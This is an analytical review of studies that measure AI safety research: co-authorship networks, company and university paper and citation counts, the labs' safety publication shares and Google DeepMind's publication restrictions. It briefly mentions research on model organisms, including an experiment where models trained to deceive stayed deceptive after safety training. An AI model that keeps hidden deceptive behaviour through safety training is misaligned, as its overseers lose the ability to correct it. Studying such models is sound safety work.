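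*What holds AI safety together?* instead uses a hand-picked list of papers. Its authors, social science PhD students at Columbia University, wanted to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers and added others by following social media, the two alignment forums and the publications of prominent researchers. They checked the list against four reading lists, including a Harvard course syllabus by Boaz Barak and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

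The 200 papers date from 2015 to 2025 and have 1,815 different authors at 363 institutions. The papers average at least nine authors each, compared with 5.5 for AI preprints in 2025, so the list is weighted towards work by large teams.

The students built two networks from these papers, one linking people who wrote a paper together and the other linking institutions whose staff did so. They then measured how central each person or institution was.

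Betweenness centrality measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others in a network. A person who links two otherwise unconnected groups scores highly, even with few collaborators. In a network of medical research institutions in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026), Johns Hopkins had the highest collaboration score, at 29. Washington University scored only 4 but had very high betweenness, because it connected otherwise separate parts of the network.

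Eigenvector centrality measures how well connected an institution's partners are. Each institution's score is proportional to the sum of its partners' scores, so a link to a central institution raises the score more than a link to an isolated one.

A productive lab can score poorly on both measures. In an invented example, a lab writes nine papers alone and one with University A, which also writes one with Universities B and C. The lab has an author on ten of the 11 papers but has only one partner, because the nine papers it wrote alone create no links.

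| Institution | Papers | Eigenvector score | Pairs it connects |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A | 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| University B | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| University C | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Lab | 10 | 0.46 | 0 |

Each institution's score is the sum of its partners' scores divided by about 2.2. The lab's only partner has a score of 1.00, so the lab's score is 1.00 / 2.2, or about 0.46. University A has the highest betweenness because the shortest routes from the lab to B and to C both go through it.

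The 200-paper network has a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers, but elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality and the three labs rank much lower. The students conclude that the labs are relatively insular.

That conclusion reasonably describes who writes with whom, but the students' weighting of links also favours universities. If a paper has *a* authors at one institution and *b* at another, the link between them has a weight of ln(1 + *ab*). A lab with nine authors on a paper and one outside co-author gets a link of ln(10), or 2.3. On a paper by ten authors at ten universities, each university gets nine links of ln(2), for a total of 6.2. Each university therefore gains more than twice as much weight from one author as the lab does from nine. Broad surveys and position papers often involve many institutions, and a few such papers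 could considerably increase universities' weight in a collection of 200.

Centrality in this sense isn't influence either. A lab's paper can change what the whole field works on without a single outside co-author.

The students also calculated assortativity, which measures whether institutions link mainly to others of their own type. It would be 1 if universities linked only to universities and companies only to companies, and about 0 if type made no difference. They got 0.087, so type made little difference, which seems to conflict with the labs' insularity. But Maganur and Kejriwal's collaboration index showed far fewer mixed papers than random teams would produce. The measures can differ because assortativity ignores papers from a single institution. If a lab writes 90 papers alone and ten with universities, it does most of its work alone, but all of its links are with universities.

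### The people who connect the sectors

Academic and company authors form distinct clusters in the network of individuals, but more than 95% of all authors belong to one connected group. The students attribute this connection to a small number of people who list different affiliations on different papers. They make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them changed sector mid-career, rather than joining a company or nonprofit after publishing as graduate students.

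The two percentages are incompatible if "above the 75th percentile" means a full quarter of the authors. A quarter of 1,815 is 454 people, and 60% of that is 272, but 10% of all authors is about 181. The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Someone with only one paper in the collection never lies on a shortest route, because their co-authors are all linked to each other. If more than three-quarters of the authors score zero, those above the 75th percentile are the ones who score more than zero. Both percentages can hold only if there are at most about 300 such authors, or 17% of the total.

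This also makes the contrast between 10% and 60% less striking than it looks. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to have a betweenness above zero or to have different affiliations on different papers, so it is fairer to compare the connecting authors with others who have two or more. The students don't report how many authors do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a larger collection of 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences, and 22% of the authors had at least two. If the same were true of the 200 papers, about 400 authors would have two or more, and people with several affiliations could make up as much as 45% of them. They would still be overrepresented among the connecting authors at 60%, but by much less.

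Dependence on a few connecting people may also be common in research networks. Roytburg and Miller studied links between safety and ethics researchers, rather than between universities and companies, and found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of those links. When they removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose from 83% to 91%. The students would need to compare AI safety with another field to show that people who move between sectors are unusually important in it. Anna Thieser, one of the students, wrote that they want such a comparison, either with research on AI capabilities or with another technology that has close ties to industry.

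### Objections to the list

The students asked for corrections, and several readers thought that 200 papers were too few. One noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that including similar programmes and nonprofits would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. Another suggested lowering the bar for quality, adding many more papers and checking whether the results changed, which the students agreed would be an important test. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared that these would distort the picture of a field whose researchers use different vocabularies.

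The objection about fellowships is more damaging to the finding on universities, because fellowship programmes may account for some of the universities' centrality. A commenter suggested that universities may look so central because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students accepted that this was possible and added that fellows might list their graduate school as their affiliation. They said they would check how common this is and try to mark which connecting authors were mentors or fellows.

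Another commenter objected that the list reflects what a particular community regards as important, and suggested adding a citation analysis. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda on the list. Thieser answered that every hand-picked sample reflects opinions and asked which people or institutions would balance it. She thought that citation counts were hard to adjust for a paper's age, and that a citation can express disagreement as well as approval. The study was about collaboration rather than influence, so shared authorship was easier to interpret.

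Her answer explains the choice of links, but the choice of papers is still a problem, because the reading lists come from people with their own view of the field and a paper by an unknown university group is unlikely to appear on any of them. The students had promised a follow-up with a revised network. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, appears to continue the project. Its abstract repeats that people with hybrid credentials connect the academic and company worlds, but contains no new figures.

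### Why the labs look large in one collection and small in the other

The leading labs have an author on at most about a tenth of the conference papers, yet each has more papers on the hand-picked list than any university, because well-known papers are more likely to be picked. Suppose labs write 10% of a field's papers, and each of their papers is five times as likely to be picked as a paper from elsewhere. Lab papers would then make up 36% of the list (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9)). A lab's paper might be more likely to be picked because it is better, because it reports on a model that nobody else could study, or because more people follow the lab's announcements.

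*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, roughly 20 times as many as the canon. The author started with about 350 papers and gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then picked out about 3,000 that were clearly about safety. The author thinks that most papers in the database aren't substantive and that academics often write them to advance their careers. If that's right, the canon is the better guide to who is making progress. But the author was new to the field, and the canon can't be used to test this judgement because its papers were chosen by reputation, which leaves out overlooked work.

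The gap is wider because labs publish some work outside conferences. An important result that appears only on a company's website can be included in the canon but not in the conference tracker. Even the citation-based database initially missed two papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, because their preprint versions had almost no citations.

The collections also cover different periods. Three-quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, when most of the growth came from people with no tie to a listed organisation. The canon covers 2015 to 2025. At the start of that period, the conferences published only a handful of safety papers a year, and a few labs and nonprofits could account for much of the field.

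## Five companies and six universities compared by papers and by citations

The conference tracker counts obscure and famous papers equally, and the list of 200 leaves obscure papers out. Strauss and colleagues counted both papers and citations for five companies and six American universities. The universities wrote more of the safety papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for theirs than any of the universities.

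### The papers

The companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's figures include the rest of Google. The universities are Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025.

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for papers from these institutions with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. They filled gaps in OpenAlex with research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, and took citation counts from Google Scholar. They then narrowed the collection to safety papers and used a language model to assign each paper to one of eight subjects.

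They then adjusted both papers and citations with a fractional count by author.

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, before adjustment | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional count | 438 | 255 | 37% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional count | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional count | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

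The adjustment lowers the universities' count more because their papers have more co-authors from elsewhere. On average, a university kept 55% of the credit for a safety paper and a company kept 67%. Strauss and colleagues also found that safety made up a larger share of output at companies, 16% compared with 12% at universities, although the companies' 255 of 1,527 is closer to 17%.

The stated total of 9,439 generative AI papers is 1,178 more than the breakdown, which lists 6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies, or 8,261 in all. That difference is exactly the number of safety papers. After the adjustment, the breakdown lists 3,140 university papers, and adding the 438 safety papers again gives the table's figure, 3,578. Most likely, the rows labelled "all generative AI" leave out the safety papers, in which case the stated total is right. If Strauss and colleagues instead counted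 the safety papers twice, safety would make up 14% of the universities' output and 20% of the companies', so companies would still have the higher share.

### The citations

Citations of all the generative AI papers, including those on safety, break down as follows.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
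| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

Google DeepMind has more citations than the top four universities combined, and 58% of the five companies' citations. Microsoft averages 32 citations per paper, barely above the University of Washington's 30. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have the highest averages, but only about 60 papers each, so a few famous papers can account for much of their total.

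Anthropic has the most citations for safety papers, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All of Anthropic's research together has 8,127 citations, so Google DeepMind's safety papers must have fewer than that, which is less than 12% of its total of 69,453. Most of Google DeepMind's lead over the universities therefore comes from research on other subjects.

Strauss and colleagues also checked whether companies are cited more merely because they work on more popular subjects. They used a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *P* that a paper is among the most-cited 1%:

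ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β_subject + γ_group + δ_subject,group

Here β₀ is a baseline, β depends on which safety subject the paper covers, if any, and γ depends on whether a company or a university wrote it. The last term, δ, allows the companies' advantage to differ between subjects. They report that the probability is at most 2% for university papers and around 9% for company papers.

The 9% can't be an average over all company papers if the top 1% means the top 1% of this collection. Companies account for 27% of the entries before adjustment, so even if every paper in the top 1% came from a company, that would be only 3.7% of company papers (1 / 0.27). The 9% presumably applies to particular subjects. The regression also doesn't control for publication date. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, so its papers are older on average and have had longer to collect citations.

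### Errors and omissions

The largest known error lowers the companies' citation total. The collection omits citations to a 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training language models to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues noticed the omission themselves. OpenAlex had only an earlier version, without a citation count, while the published paper had about 13,000 citations, more than MIT received for all 607 of its generative AI papers. Including them would move OpenAI well past Anthropic in safety citations.

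This also shows how much one paper can change the totals. The citations that Strauss and colleagues report for each institution and safety subject add up to about 29,500. They omit entries below 150 citations, but even if every omitted entry were just under 150, the total would be below 38,000. The missing paper would therefore account for more than a quarter of all safety citations in the comparison.

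Two other omissions probably hurt the companies as well. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards.

Other choices favour the companies. A university paper had to contain one of the search terms, but everything that counted as research on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites was included as generative AI, whatever its topic. This has little effect on the number of papers, since leaving out those two companies would lower the companies' share of generative AI papers only from 30% to 28%. The search terms may have more effect on average citations. They can match papers about GPT by medical and social science staff who don't do AI research, as well as papers about electrical transformers. Such papers would add few citations, so they would raise a university's paper count and lower its average citations without reducing its total.

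A bigger problem is that the five companies cover much of corporate research, while the six universities are a small part of academia. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, studied about 77,000 AI papers from 2012 to 2021. Google, Microsoft and Facebook received almost 80% of the citations to company papers. University citations were far more spread out, and the ten most-cited universities included Toronto, Oxford and Cambridge, which Strauss and colleagues left out.

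The six universities average 13,143 citations each for generative AI. Adding three more with the same average would bring the academic total to about 118,000, almost level with the companies, and adding a fourth would put academia ahead. In Färber and Tampakis's data, the average company paper had 83.6 citations and the average university paper about 17, but only 1,500 papers were written entirely by companies, compared with 72,000 entirely by universities. Multiplying these figures gives about 125,000 citations for the companies and 1.2 million for the universities. Joint papers had about 266,000, so universities working alone received roughly three-quarters of the total.

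The ranking of individual institutions is more reliable. Correcting the largest known error would widen the labs' lead, and irrelevant papers in the university counts wouldn't explain that lead, since they don't reduce a university's total. It is therefore reasonable to believe that each of the three leading labs had more safety citations than any of these six universities. The data don't show that companies as a whole had more than universities as a whole, and they contradict the claim that these companies wrote most of the safety papers. The comparison excludes nonprofits and fellowship programmes.

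The data are also getting old. Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* in 2026, but it covers the same papers, which stop in March 2025. Three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference tracker date from 2025 or 2026, so the comparison misses most of the recent growth. Citation patterns may also have changed, since companies working alone wrote only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

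### What citations say about influence

The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the study's lead author, concludes from these results that corporate labs increasingly set the research agenda. A citation does show that another researcher noticed a paper and found some reason to mention it. When Färber and Tampakis excluded the most-cited papers in each group, company papers still tended to have more citations than university papers, so a few famous papers don't explain all of the companies' advantage.

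Companies average more citations per paper than universities largely because a few companies write papers that thousands of people cite. Among papers at five leading AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but the median was five for both. In the full collection, the companies' average fell from 83.6 to 41.3 without Google, and to 24.3 without the three companies that published the most, compared with about 17 for universities.

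Those papers may be better, but Färber and Tampakis caution against assuming so, because quality also includes plausibility, originality and value to society. They also looked at electrical engineering, where company papers averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers (7.4 compared with 8.3). Working for a company evidently doesn't bring extra citations in every field, so the explanation must be particular to AI.

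One possible explanation is access to large models. A lab that has it can report results that nobody else could have obtained, and anyone who wants to discuss them has to cite the lab. Another is practical use, since many of the 13,000 citations of the paper by Ouyang and colleagues probably come from people who wanted a more useful chatbot. Both are forms of influence, but neither shows that a paper made AI safer.

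Fame is harder to assess, but Färber and Tampakis measured online attention with a score based on news articles, blogs and social media. Company papers averaged 28.6 and university papers 12, although the median was three for both. This part of the study included only 294 company papers, and one scored 3,051. Without it, the company average would be about 18. Attention and citations were only weakly correlated, and one would expect a stronger correlation if publicity were the main reason company papers are cited so often.

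Companies' tendency to cite each other is far too small to explain why company papers in Strauss and colleagues' collection have three and a half times as many citations as university papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that industry-funded papers favour other industry-funded papers in their citations by only about 2%.

Counts of papers and citations don't show who sets the research agenda, because researchers can cite a company's paper without changing what they study. Timing would be better evidence. Färber and Tampakis describe a study by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019. University papers trailed company papers by about two years in their use of fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement". This supports the view that companies lead, at least in AI as a whole, but a company can also be early to adopt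 an idea that came from a university. Strauss and colleagues say that academics often establish the fundamental concepts that companies then refine and apply, and that their own count doesn't measure originality.

### Subjects that companies and universities neglect

The companies lead in safety citations mainly because of their work on alignment and testing. More of the universities' impact comes from work on ethics and bias, including unfair treatment of particular groups in hiring or medical care.

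These categories are broad. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a system functional and helpful as well as harmless, so research that mainly improves a product can count. The testing category includes performance benchmarks. The companies' lead therefore may not extend to the work that a foundation interested in misaligned AI cares about.

Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about what happens after a company releases a model. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for terms related to eight areas of risk.

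| Area | University papers | Company papers | University citations | Company citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 880 | 1,239 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1,737 | 1,748 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 282 | 971 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 198 | 581 |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 279 | 39 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 226 | 122 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 41 | 19 |

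According to Strauss and colleagues, papers in these areas make up 6% of the universities' output and 4% of the companies'. The universities wrote about six times as many papers as the companies on medicine and nearly seven times as many on misinformation, compared with 2.3 times as many on generative AI overall. But the companies' nine papers on medicine received more citations than the universities' 53.

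Keyword searches like this miss papers that use other words. The terms for medicine include "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so the search could miss a paper about how a chatbot advises patients. The subject categories also understate work on deployed products, because several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were classified under alignment.

The AI Disclosures Project also overstates the finding when it says 96% of the companies' safety work stops before release. The 4% is a share of all their generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so the remaining 96% isn't a share of safety research.

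### Why they neglect them

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons for the companies' priorities. The first is commercial, since alignment and testing make a product more usable, while research on how it harms users could damage the company's reputation or help someone sue it. The second is concern about existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who worry about this tend to see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it before release and pay less attention to how people use it.

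The AI Disclosures Project illustrates the commercial explanation with a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, after which users complained that the model agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged that its deployment process had no specific tests for sycophancy. Nathan Lambert, whom the project quotes, thought this was an honest technical mistake, since OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over keeping people hooked. The project replies that even if this is true, competition for market share explains why OpenAI released the update despite conflicting test results. A single incident can't show which explanation is right, because a company under commercial pressure can also make honest mistakes.

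The universities' record is a stronger objection. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers were in the neglected areas, not much more than the companies' 4%. Something other than the wish to protect a product must be holding their research back. Lack of data is a plausible cause, and one that Strauss and colleagues emphasise. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their products, and they seldom share the records. Lack of data can't explain the companies' own low share, but they may do the research and keep it private, or publish it in system cards, which the comparison excludes. A low count of papers therefore doesn't show that a company ignores these problems.

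Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to companies' usage records, with legal protection for both sides. This would also test their explanation, because if universities then published much more on deployed products, lack of access was probably the main obstacle.

More recent evidence also suggests that the neglect isn't confined to companies. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. The leading labs can't be responsible for most of this, because they had an author on at most about a tenth of the safety papers in the conference tracker. If that share were the same in Silva's sample and none of the labs' papers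 mentioned such harms, the rate among the other safety papers would still be only about 12%.

Silva's definitions partly explain the gap between 11% and 78%. Silva classes papers about harm that AI does to people and groups as ethics, and papers about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. A paper on discrimination by a chatbot would normally count as ethics, so safety research looks less concerned with discrimination than it would under a broader definition. Strauss and colleagues use a broader definition that includes ethics and bias as one of its eight subjects, which is one reason universities write so many of the safety papers in their comparison.

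## What three leading labs publish about safety and what they hold back

A company can keep a result private because publishing it would help competitors, embarrass the company or show someone how to attack its models. Counts of papers leave out such results. The subjects of the labs' published safety research therefore depend on what the labs choose to publish as well as what they study.

### Eighty papers from 2022 to 2024

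*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by subject. The review, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers January 2022 to July 2024.

A paper qualified if one of the labs published it on its website or if the first author listed one of them as an affiliation. A paper led by a university could therefore qualify if a lab posted it. The paper also had to help developers build systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. That definition is broader than alignment because it covers deliberate misuse, but it leaves out most work on bias and privacy.

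Delaney and colleagues found the papers by reading through the companies' websites and searching arXiv for safety-related terms in titles. They then put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

| Subject | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on better judgements of their output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
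| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make a model report what it believes | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Find alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
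| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 0 | 0% |

The largest category combines very different kinds of work, including RLHF, which companies already use, and debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods they could use soon, so readers can infer little from the 39% about how much the labs were working on supervising systems more capable than people.

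The labs did some work in areas where the table shows a zero. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate, and had a team working on game theory. The search missed this work for reasons such as a first author at another institution or a title without the right keywords. A lab with only one paper in the table may also have made a large contribution. Anthropic researchers pioneered the study of model organisms, and Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which models trained to deceive generally remained deceptive after safety training.

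The table covers a period that ended in July 2024, before most of the growth in safety research. The conference tracker includes papers into 2026 and has few on control or model organisms, but it omits too much work on these subjects to show whether the labs still neglect them.

### Why labs study some subjects more than others

Since some research stays private, Delaney and colleagues also considered how much a company would benefit from research on each subject. They looked at the company's reputation, present or future regulation, and whether the research would make its products more useful.

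Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to offend users, helps prevent output that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech, and produces more helpful answers.

The case for interpretability is less clear. Few customers would notice progress, but it could attract technical staff. Understanding models better could also make them easier to improve. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explanations of AI decisions, and a company that understood its models well could comply more easily than its competitors. But it might worry that better explanations would encourage governments to demand them.

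Model organisms are simpler than the best available models, so studying them does little to improve a company's products. The work also carries some risk. News that a company had deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results could strengthen the case for regulation. If something went wrong, a company that had known of the danger might be more likely to be found negligent.

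The obstacle in multi-agent safety is that when several companies' systems cause harm by interacting, it may be hard to say which company is responsible, so each has less reason to prevent the harm. Safety by design would take years and might require companies to abandon methods that work well commercially.

Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and managers out of their analysis, although concern about large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three labs. They found it unclear how these values would affect the choice of subject, and thought companies might become more driven by profit. But Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that its history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. This makes it harder to predict from incentives alone what a particular lab will study.

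### Papers missing from the collection

The first version of Delaney and colleagues' review left out some relevant papers because of an error in the code for the arXiv search. The corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, gives the number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another. The table's percentages and the total of 80 both require 19, so 17 may be left over from the earlier version.

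Correcting the code didn't solve a problem with the search itself. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the review, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the data missed about half of DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability. He listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broader definition, and two blog posts he considered comparable to research notes the review included for Anthropic.

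Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He declined to add them because correcting for one company would make the comparison inconsistent. Anthropic's notes had qualified because its website called them papers, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

The omissions affect the comparison between labs more than the overall breakdown. Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30% (26 of 87) and lower Anthropic's share of the interpretability work from about two-thirds to about half. Papers from the other labs may be missing too, so neither share of Anthropic's is a reliable basis for ranking the labs.

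Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, took the small total as evidence that most safety research came from outside the leading labs. The labs' small share in the conference tracker supports this in terms of volume. Ryan Greenblatt, who led a paper on control from outside the labs, objected that counting papers was a poor way to settle the question, but he thought that outside research was competitive in total and had probably done more for safety. The review's data can't be used to test his judgement of quality.

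### Safety's share of the labs' research posts

Delaney and colleagues counted the labs' safety papers but not their other research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure safety's share of all their research, using the labs' own websites up to the end of 2025.

| Lab | Items | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 | 17 |
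| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 | 78 |

The author gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each lab to show how the share of safety items had changed. That share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

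The author acknowledges that the levels aren't comparable between labs. Google DeepMind's figures come from an index of papers, while those for the other labs come from posts that each company chose to feature on its blog. OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for a post than Anthropic. The author thinks the DeepMind index better reflects how researchers spend their time.

The trends are more informative than the levels, but they are also uncertain. In a year with six OpenAI posts, replacing one post on another subject with a safety post changes the share by 17 percentage points. Rounding also loses information. If the model gave each of ten titles a 45% chance of being about safety, none would count, although those estimates imply that four or five were. And a study's purpose is often unclear from its title alone.

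The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-focused company rests mostly on its work around 2023. But the author also suggests that safety research's share of Anthropic's blog may have fallen because staff who work on products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to publish more. In that case, Anthropic could have published as much safety research as before, or more. The falling share is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic's research priorities changed, though it is good evidence that its blog did.

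### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the embargo covered some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

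Three former scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such studies need not concern safety, but a paper showing how to make a chatbot ignore its rules also reveals a weakness in a product, so this reluctance could easily affect safety research.

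DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. But in a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and then chief executive, said that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable.

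Hassabis was speaking about AI research in general, and the evidence on safety research is thinner. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* mentions safety researchers at DeepMind, known to its author, who seem to have more trouble than before getting resources or permission to publish, but it doesn't say how many there are or identify the papers.

Contracts may also limit what staff say outside their papers. Most employees at DeepMind's London lab signed a broad agreement not to disparage the company, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. Some say it prevents them from telling the public about possible harms from AI. It isn't clear whether Google could enforce the agreement. Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, according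 to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

Another change in 2026 could lower the count of DeepMind's papers even if its researchers publish as much as before. Google planned to move a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from DeepMind to Google's global affairs department in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that being closer to the company's lobbyists would make the team less independent. If the team's members now list their affiliation as Google instead of Google DeepMind, a count limited to DeepMind will miss their papers. This would not affect Strauss and colleagues' comparison of companies and universities, because it combines DeepMind with the rest of Google.

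### How withholding changes the counts

Withholding research can make a lab look more or less focused on safety than it is. Suppose a lab does 100 studies a year, 30 of them on safety. If it publishes 80% of both kinds, it puts out 24 safety papers and 56 others, so safety makes up 30% of its papers, the same share as in its research. If it then publishes only 30% of the other studies, it puts out 24 safety papers and 21 others. Safety's share of its papers rises to 53%, although its research has not changed.

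More generally, let *s* be safety's share of the research, *p* the proportion of safety studies that the lab publishes and *q* the proportion of other studies that it publishes. Safety's share of the published work is then

sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

This equals *s* only if *p* and *q* are the same (except for a lab that does only safety research or none). OpenAI's rising share could therefore mean that it did more safety research or became more secretive about capabilities.

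An embargo also distorts comparisons between years. The number of safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. If a lab's output grew at that rate every year and it delayed every paper by six months, it would publish 29% fewer papers in any year than without the delay (1 − 1/√2). DeepMind's embargo covers only some papers, so the effect on its total should be smaller.

Withholding also lowers the labs' apparent share of the field. The three leading labs had an author on about 10% of the safety papers in the conference tracker. If they withheld one paper for each one they published and nobody else withheld any, their true share would be 18% (20 of 110 papers). To account for half of the research, they would have to withhold eight papers for each one they published, which is a lot but not impossible.

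Withheld papers can more easily distort the breakdown by subject. Delaney and colleagues suspect that labs are especially likely to withhold robustness research, because it can help attackers, while interpretability is relatively safe to publish. If the labs had published only half of their robustness papers but all of their other work, the true total would be 90 papers, including 20 on robustness. Robustness would then make up 22% instead of 13% and narrowly overtake interpretability.

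When a lab chooses what to publish based on the results, that is harder to detect than any of this. If it publishes the tests its model passes and withholds the ones it fails, it may appear to publish plenty while giving readers a false idea of how safe the model is.

### When withholding safety research is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest for defences that work only while attackers don't understand them. A lab that explains exactly how it detects requests for help with a biological weapon also shows people how to disguise such requests. Delaying publication can also help, because it gives the lab time to fix a flaw before describing it.

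Safety research can also improve a product, as RLHF did. Publishing a similar method today could help competitors or foreign governments build more powerful systems. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might therefore welcome some secrecy. Hassabis told Albergotti that slower progress "may be a good thing", because society has many questions to settle first.

A safety method protects only the models of companies that know about it. If one lab discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive and keeps this to itself, other companies may go on using the method, and university researchers may spend a year rediscovering what the lab already knows.

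People at leading labs have told Albergotti that secrecy doesn't slow progress much, because researchers change jobs so often that the labs might as well publish. Nolan's figures make this plausible for companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. But knowledge that spreads through hiring mostly reaches companies that can afford to hire, so universities, nonprofits and governments gain much less from it.

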